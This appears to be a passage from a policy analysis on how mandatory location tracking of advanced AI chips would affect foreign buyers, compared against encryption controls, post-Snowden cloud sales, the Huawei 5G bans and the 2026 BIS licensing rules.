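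A location check differs from a chip that lets the police read messages, as the CAIS Action Fund says, but the encryption debate did produce the kind of rumour that ITI worries about. A government advisory panel reported in 1998 that foreign customers were hearing, often from their own governments and local security companies, that all American encryption products had a back door. The rumour was false, but it had grown out of Washington's repeated demands for access to keys. The panel believed the rumour had hurt the credibility of American products, though it gave no figure for lost sales.

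The export limits weakened American encryption, whereas tracking would not slow a chip down. Rivals could also copy encryption at almost no cost, which *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) gives as the usual explanation for why the controls failed. Huawei can't increase its supply of high-bandwidth memory by copying files.

### Cloud and network equipment after 2013

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed how the agency collected data from American internet companies under a programme called PRISM, which gave foreign customers evidence of US surveillance. If that evidence had driven most of them away, there would be reason to worry that a location ping from AI chips could do the same.

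The think tank ITIF (2013) predicted that US cloud companies could lose between $22 billion and $35 billion in revenue by 2016. The lower figure assumes that they would lose 10% of the foreign market (Castro, 2013, *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*). That assumption came partly from a survey in which 10% of foreign respondents had cancelled a project with an American provider (Channel Futures, *NSA PRISM Costs U.S. Cloud Services Providers Billions*). But a company that cancels one project may keep ten others, so cancellations by 10% of respondents can easily amount to much less than 10% of sales.

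Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* put the cost at up to $180 billion, or a quarter of IT service providers' revenue, but only if customers cared more about spying than about the business benefits of the cloud.

Most of them evidently didn't. Revenue at Amazon's cloud business rose from about $3 billion in 2013 to $12 billion in 2016. Amazon does not publish how much of that came from abroad, but later figures for Europe are consistent with this. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates that European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google took most of the rest. American companies might have grown even faster without the disclosures, so they may still have lost some sales.

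In 2015 Microsoft announced a version of its cloud for German customers in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom would control access to the data. Three years later Microsoft closed it to new customers. The service cost more than the ordinary cloud and lacked some of its features, and few customers seem to have thought the extra protection was worth it.

Cisco, which sells network equipment, did worse. In November 2013 it reported that orders from emerging markets had fallen 12% from a year earlier, with drops of 18% in China, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia. Its executives said the disclosures had made some customers hesitate, especially in China, but they mostly blamed weak economies. That seems right, because orders also fell 18% in India and Mexico. Cisco's annual revenue fell from $48.6 billion to $47.1 billion, then rose to $49.2 billion the following year.

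Some governments acted on their distrust. China's central government had 60 Cisco products on its approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014, although it also wanted to help Chinese suppliers. Germany's government ended a contract with the American telecoms company Verizon. Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in December 2013. Brazilian officials told reporters that the spying had hurt Boeing, but the Swedish offer was also cheaper and included more technology sharing.

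Snowden's disclosures gave buyers more reason for alarm than chip tracking would. The NSA was collecting the contents of messages, and documents released in 2014 showed its staff opening parcels of network equipment to install surveillance devices. But tracking would be a permanent legal requirement, while cloud customers in 2013 could encrypt their data or hope that the spying would stop. The comparison is therefore reassuring about whether ordinary companies would keep buying US chips, but much less so about whether governments would.

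### Huawei and 5G

Western governments that excluded Huawei from their 5G networks feared that Beijing could use the company's equipment to spy or disrupt communications. Australia effectively banned Huawei in August 2018. Mobile operators in many other countries kept buying from it because its equipment was good and cheap and no government had ordered them to stop.

Distrust alone did not lead Britain to ban Huawei's 5G equipment. In January 2020 the government already knew the main arguments about spying but still allowed Huawei to supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the network. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, and British officials then doubted that they could rely on its future products. In July they banned new purchases from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by 2027.

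The British government expected its decisions on Huawei to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. BT, the country's largest telecoms company, replaced Huawei with Nokia and Ericsson. The switch was expensive, but BT could make it because both suppliers already made equipment of similar quality in large quantities.

German operators received no such order for several years. At the end of 2022, Huawei still supplied about 59% of the country's 5G radio equipment, according to the consultancy Strand Consult. German politicians had been arguing about the security risk since at least 2018.

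The bans had only a small effect on Huawei's total network business. Its sales to telecoms operators fell by about 7% in 2021, partly because China had finished the busiest part of its own 5G construction, and then levelled off. Huawei remained the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment.

China responded to Sweden's October 2020 ban on Huawei by giving Ericsson less business, although the company's radios had become no less trustworthy. Ericsson's share of a large 5G contract from the state-owned operator China Mobile fell from about 11% to 2%. Nokia, whose home country, Finland, had imposed no comparable ban, won about 4% after winning nothing the year before.

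Tracking resembles the 5G dispute because buyers would again ask what a foreign government might do through their equipment. But most operators that left Huawei did so because their governments required it.

### When distrust moved buyers

Many buyers switched suppliers over security concerns when a capable rival was available and either a rule delayed the sale or a government told them to switch. The table also includes China's rejection of Nvidia for comparison.

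| Case | Capable rival? | Did a rule block or delay the sale? | Did a government direct buyers? | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Yes | Yes, often by months | Partly, through support for European suppliers | Moderate, later reversed |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes, for strong products | Rarely | Real in niches, total unknown |
| Cloud after 2013 | Not at the same scale | No | Only for some public contracts | Small |
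| 5G in Britain | Yes | US rules threatened Huawei's supply | Yes | Large |
| 5G in Germany until 2022 | Yes | No ban on Huawei | No | Small |
| Nvidia in China | Partly | Yes | Yes | Very large |

Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, and people remember these ones because something dramatic happened or seemed likely to. Security rules that buyers accepted without complaint are harder to find. China also shows that a determined government can make its companies switch to local products before those are as good as the foreign ones.

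AI chip buyers most obviously lack a capable foreign supplier. Astrium could build Arabsat's satellites and Nokia could build BT's network, but Huawei can't yet supply a large foreign customer with anything close to Nvidia's best chips. Buyers also have no equivalent of the encryption plug-in, because they can't add a foreign part to an Nvidia chip to replace the American tracking.

A tracking law could delay sales, though it need not. According to CSIS, the Chip Security Act would require a security mechanism before a chip leaves the country. Shipments might have to wait if the deadline arrived before Commerce had decided which mechanisms were acceptable. A July 2025 version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), reduces this risk by offering several ways to comply. Besides pings and audits, it would have accepted an American company's periodic certification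 that all the chips under its control were accounted for, so Microsoft could have vouched for its own data centres abroad. Satellite companies lost billions even though fewer than 1% of their applications failed, so the number of days tracking adds to an order would be a better measure of its effect than the number of refusals.

The hardest condition to predict is whether governments will tell their companies to avoid American accelerators. No government outside China is known to have done so because of tracking. Malaysia and the Gulf states need American licences and have little reason to start. A European government could start more easily with its own purchases, as Germany did with Verizon. It might require, for example, that no foreign authority receive location data from its defence ministry's computers. But until a European company makes a competitive accelerator, the ministry would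 probably have to grant Nvidia an exception or buy much less computing power.

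## How tracking compares with licences, shipment halts and vendor checks

The number of buyers a tracking law drives away depends on what they would face without it. The trade groups' warnings are most convincing if, without the law, anyone outside China could order Nvidia chips and nobody would check on the chips afterwards. Malaysian buyers had something close to that until November 2026. They now need an American licence for the best chips, and Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping servers to them.

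### Selling without checks

Selling chips without checks is easiest for honest buyers at first, but it is also easiest for smugglers. When the US government discovers smuggling, it may restrict sales to whole countries because it can't tell which customers were honest.

Something like this seems to have happened in Southeast Asia. Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed, reportedly helped broker $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Reports of her relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, emerged in November, and BIS announced new licence requirements within days. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls them the first policy response to the scandal.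 The requirements also apply to a start-up in Bangkok that has never dealt with Megaspeed.

Suppose diversion by other companies has a 20% chance (an invented figure) each year of bringing such a rule to a buyer's country. The chance of at least one rule in five years would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, so a buyer planning a data centre shouldn't assume that an unchecked market will last. Location checks might reduce this risk but wouldn't remove it, because US officials were also worried about Chinese companies renting chips that never left Malaysia.

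### National quotas

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to limit how many AI chips most countries could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the "diffusion rule", divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Japan and Germany, could buy with few restrictions, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Most other countries, including Malaysia, the UAE and Poland, would each get a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so each quota was about 50,000 H100s.

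Buyers could avoid the quota in two main ways. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per customer did not count towards it, and a company that met strict security standards could get its own, much larger allowance. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes the aim as giving the most advanced technology to those willing to accept security measures, which is similar to the bargain that supporters of chip tracking have in mind.

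A quota can hurt an honest buyer far more than a location check can, because the quota can run out. The 35,000 GB300s that G42 was later approved to buy, at about 54,000 units each, would have used 2.4 times the UAE's three-year quota unless G42 had qualified for the larger allowance. A government facing that limit would have had good reason to find a second supplier even if it trusted the US government completely.

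On 13 May 2025, two days before most exporters would have had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and US partners and allies. Nobody can know how many buyers the quotas would have sent to Huawei. But foreign governments objected before the rule took effect, and there has been no comparable public protest over the tracking bill in the 18 months since its introduction. That is mildly reassuring, though governments have less reason to protest a bill that may never pass.

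### The November 2026 rule

BIS formally removed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, the day its licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil took effect. Morrison Foerster explains that qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt, although the exporter has to report the sale. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company there would have to apply for one.

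This exemption may annoy Malaysian operators more than a location check would, because their American competitors can expand while they wait. The United States wouldn't necessarily lose the business, because customers who rent from Microsoft still use American technology. But a government that wants local companies to own the data centres might consider Huawei instead.

The rule also restricts what data centres anywhere can do with their chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s or 220 B300s, or roughly three of Nvidia's standard racks. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several sites.

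Data centres that were already above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue the service, or "face future export restrictions". Johnson says the 90-day period applies to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but Morrison Foerster are probably more reliable because they cite the specific clause.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the government as still committed to promoting American technology abroad. The new rule makes it harder to promote that technology to locally owned operators in the five countries.

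### The halt in Southeast Asia

A week after the rule took effect, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers containing its chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro told their customers about the halt, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The Financial Times relied on three unnamed people, and the companies had not yet responded to requests for comment, according to Tanner's *Nvidia's manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA*.

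It was unclear whether the halt was temporary, and there was no sign by 5 December that Nvidia had lifted it. The report did not include Brazil, even though Brazilian buyers need licences too.

Richard Rudometkin, the American sales executive with a hub in Malaysia, called the new rules "another hurdle" and said it was too early to know whether they would slow his business. He told Martin that he supported safeguards against "bad players" but worried about "vilifying an entire region". A location check could ease that worry, because it would let US officials judge a customer by where its chips are and not only by its country.

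### Why a refusal pushes harder than a ping

The buyer in the earlier example, which needs the computing power of 1,000 B300s, would choose Huawei's 950DT over Nvidia only if avoiding tracking were worth more than about $226 million to it. If BIS refuses the licence, the cheaper Nvidia system is no longer an option, and the buyer only has to decide whether the Huawei system is worth its cost of about $272 million.

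If the US refused to license a sale of Nvidia chips, many buyers would probably not switch to Huawei. They could rent from an American cloud company, wait, or build something smaller. Nvidia would therefore lose the whole order, but only some of that demand would go to Huawei, which couldn't supply many such buyers anyway.

A slow licence application can be expensive even if it succeeds. Suppose an operator expects to rent out 1,000 B300s at $4 an hour, a price chosen for illustration, with every chip in use. A 180-day delay costs it 1,000 × 24 × 180 × $4, or about $17 million in revenue. At the highest estimate given earlier, $125 per chip per year, running a tracking network would cost this operator $125,000 a year, so the delay costs as much as 138 years of tracking. This leaves out the operator's privacy concerns, but they would have to be very strong to make a six-month delay preferable.

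Chinese cloud companies are the clearest recent example of buyers moving orders because of restrictions. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are shifting part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips because of the November rule. They have Beijing's encouragement and better access to Huawei than a Malaysian company does, so buyers elsewhere may react less strongly. No buyer is publicly known to have moved a budget because of location checks.

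An open-ended halt is especially hard on buyers, because they don't know whether to wait or find another supplier. It also makes the fear of a kill switch look slightly misplaced, since Nvidia can apparently stop the next delivery to Kuala Lumpur by telling Dell not to send it, while its location software can't turn off a chip that is already there.

### Fleet Intelligence and the Senate hearing

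The scope of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign neoclouds is unclear because Nvidia did not define "neocloud" in its announcement of 30 November. The company also did not give a starting date or explain what would happen to a customer who refused. The requirement would presumably not cover a ministry running chips for its own use, but it might cover a state-backed company that rents out computing.

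Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that chips are where they should be. About 100,000 GPUs already run the software, less than 2% of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Many neoclouds will probably have to install the software for the first time.

There is little evidence yet of how customers feel about the requirement, because only a few days have passed. Rudometkin's support for the software depended on whether it helped his customers get approval, so he might be less keen if they got nothing in return.

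Jensen Huang discussed the software in his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026). He said Nvidia had developed it to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling". He wanted industry and government to work together and promised Nvidia would share information. He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting or would divert them to China.

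Huang still wants the world to build its AI on American technology, and he evidently thinks that goal is compatible with requiring some foreign customers to run location software. That weakens the trade groups' argument that tracking would seriously damage the American AI stack, since Nvidia has more to lose from such damage than almost anyone.

But Nvidia was under heavy political pressure. On the day of the announcement, House minority leader Hakeem Jeffries said the annual defence bill should include restrictions to keep advanced American technology from China, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The next day, House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, Mollman reports. Nvidia may have expected the software to drive away some customers and decided that angering Congress would be worse.

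The hearing also suggests that Congress is unlikely to accept a return to unchecked sales. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). If senators reject tracking, they may well choose stricter licensing instead.

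### What a law would add to Nvidia's requirement

A law might change little in the daily work of a neocloud that already runs Fleet Intelligence, because its chips would keep reporting much the same information. The main additions would be the bill's reporting duty, the possible central record and the prospect of further requirements.

A tracking law would matter much more to buyers that Nvidia's requirement doesn't cover. These probably include defence ministries and other government bodies, which have the best reasons to keep locations private. Even if every neocloud accepts Fleet Intelligence without complaint, that will be weak evidence of how these buyers would respond to a law.

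A neocloud that dislikes Nvidia's tracking requirement can try AMD for now, but the Chip Security Act would cover AMD's advanced chips too. Nvidia may therefore lose more customers through its own requirement than it would under a law, while American suppliers as a whole may lose fewer, because some of those customers would move from Nvidia to another one. Whatever its trade groups say, Nvidia has a commercial reason to prefer a law now that it has imposed tracking itself.

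A law could also protect buyers by limiting what officials do with the data and requiring them to consult the public before demanding more. Nvidia can change its terms of sale whenever it likes, but a buyer who trusts Nvidia more than Congress might still prefer a contract.

### Whether tracking has earned any buyer looser controls

No buyer is publicly known to have received a licence or an exemption in return for accepting location tracking. BIS attached security and reporting conditions to the Gulf approvals, but it has not disclosed whether they included location checks. The November rule exempts buyers based on where they are headquartered. Nvidia had no power to grant faster approvals, and on 30 November it did not offer them to neoclouds in return for installing its software.

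The US government has loosened controls in exchange for other safeguards. The January 2026 policy that opened the way for H200 sales to China replaced a presumption of refusal, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Its conditions, published in the Federal Register, include screening remote users and limiting shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive. If BIS will approve some chips for China on these terms, it could presumably approve more for Malaysian buyers who accept tracking, but so far it hasn't committed to this.

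Nor does the tracking bill promise an exemption in any version released so far, though the final defence package could go further.

BIS could make the offer without waiting for Congress. It is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027 and could extend American companies' exemption to foreign operators that accept location checks. BIS required licences for the five countries because it feared diversion, which location checks address directly. BIS would have less reason to relax the separate restriction on serving Chinese customers.

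### Design choices that could change buyers' reactions

A tracking system can be more or less intrusive, and most of the concessions to buyers would make enforcement somewhat harder.

| Design question | Version that buyers would probably prefer | Cost to enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records? | The operator or its own government, with BIS told of failures | Washington has to trust them to report failures |
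| What do the checks cover? | Location only | They miss Chinese companies renting chips abroad |
| How do the checks work? | A choice of ping, inspection or company attestation | A dishonest company could give a false attestation |
| What follows a failed check? | Time for repairs and a chance to explain | A smuggler has longer to disappear |
| Who makes the rules? | The United States and its allies together | Agreement could take years |
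| What does the buyer get? | A licence exemption or a faster decision | BIS has fewer chances to refuse a bad sale |

Buyers will prefer different methods. A commercial operator would probably find a ping less trouble than admitting inspectors. A ministry with an offline data centre might rather host an occasional inspection than open its firewall. The bill would accept inspections, attestations or pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), so Commerce could let customers choose. It should probably be wary of attestations from small resellers, since the shell companies behind many smuggling schemes would readily sign false ones.

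Fleet Intelligence is available as open source, so a foreign security agency can inspect its code, which should reduce the fear of a hidden function. But Nvidia also offers it as a managed service, and a customer can't learn from the code what Nvidia or BIS will do with the results. A rule limiting how long they keep location data and whom they share it with would address that worry more directly.

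The November rule will make it difficult to limit checks to location. An operator needs records of its customers and how much computing they use to show that it gives Chinese companies less than 12 million units of computing performance. BIS could collect those records separately under that rule. If it adds them to the chip-tracking system instead, buyers who accepted a location check will have good reason to feel misled.

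Shared rules would help most with countries that trust their neighbours more than the US government. If Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands required the same checks on their own advanced accelerators, tracking would look less like an American demand, and buyers couldn't avoid it by choosing a supplier in one of those countries. Huawei would remain outside the agreement, but many of the governments most worried about foreign control would like depending on China even less than depending on the US.
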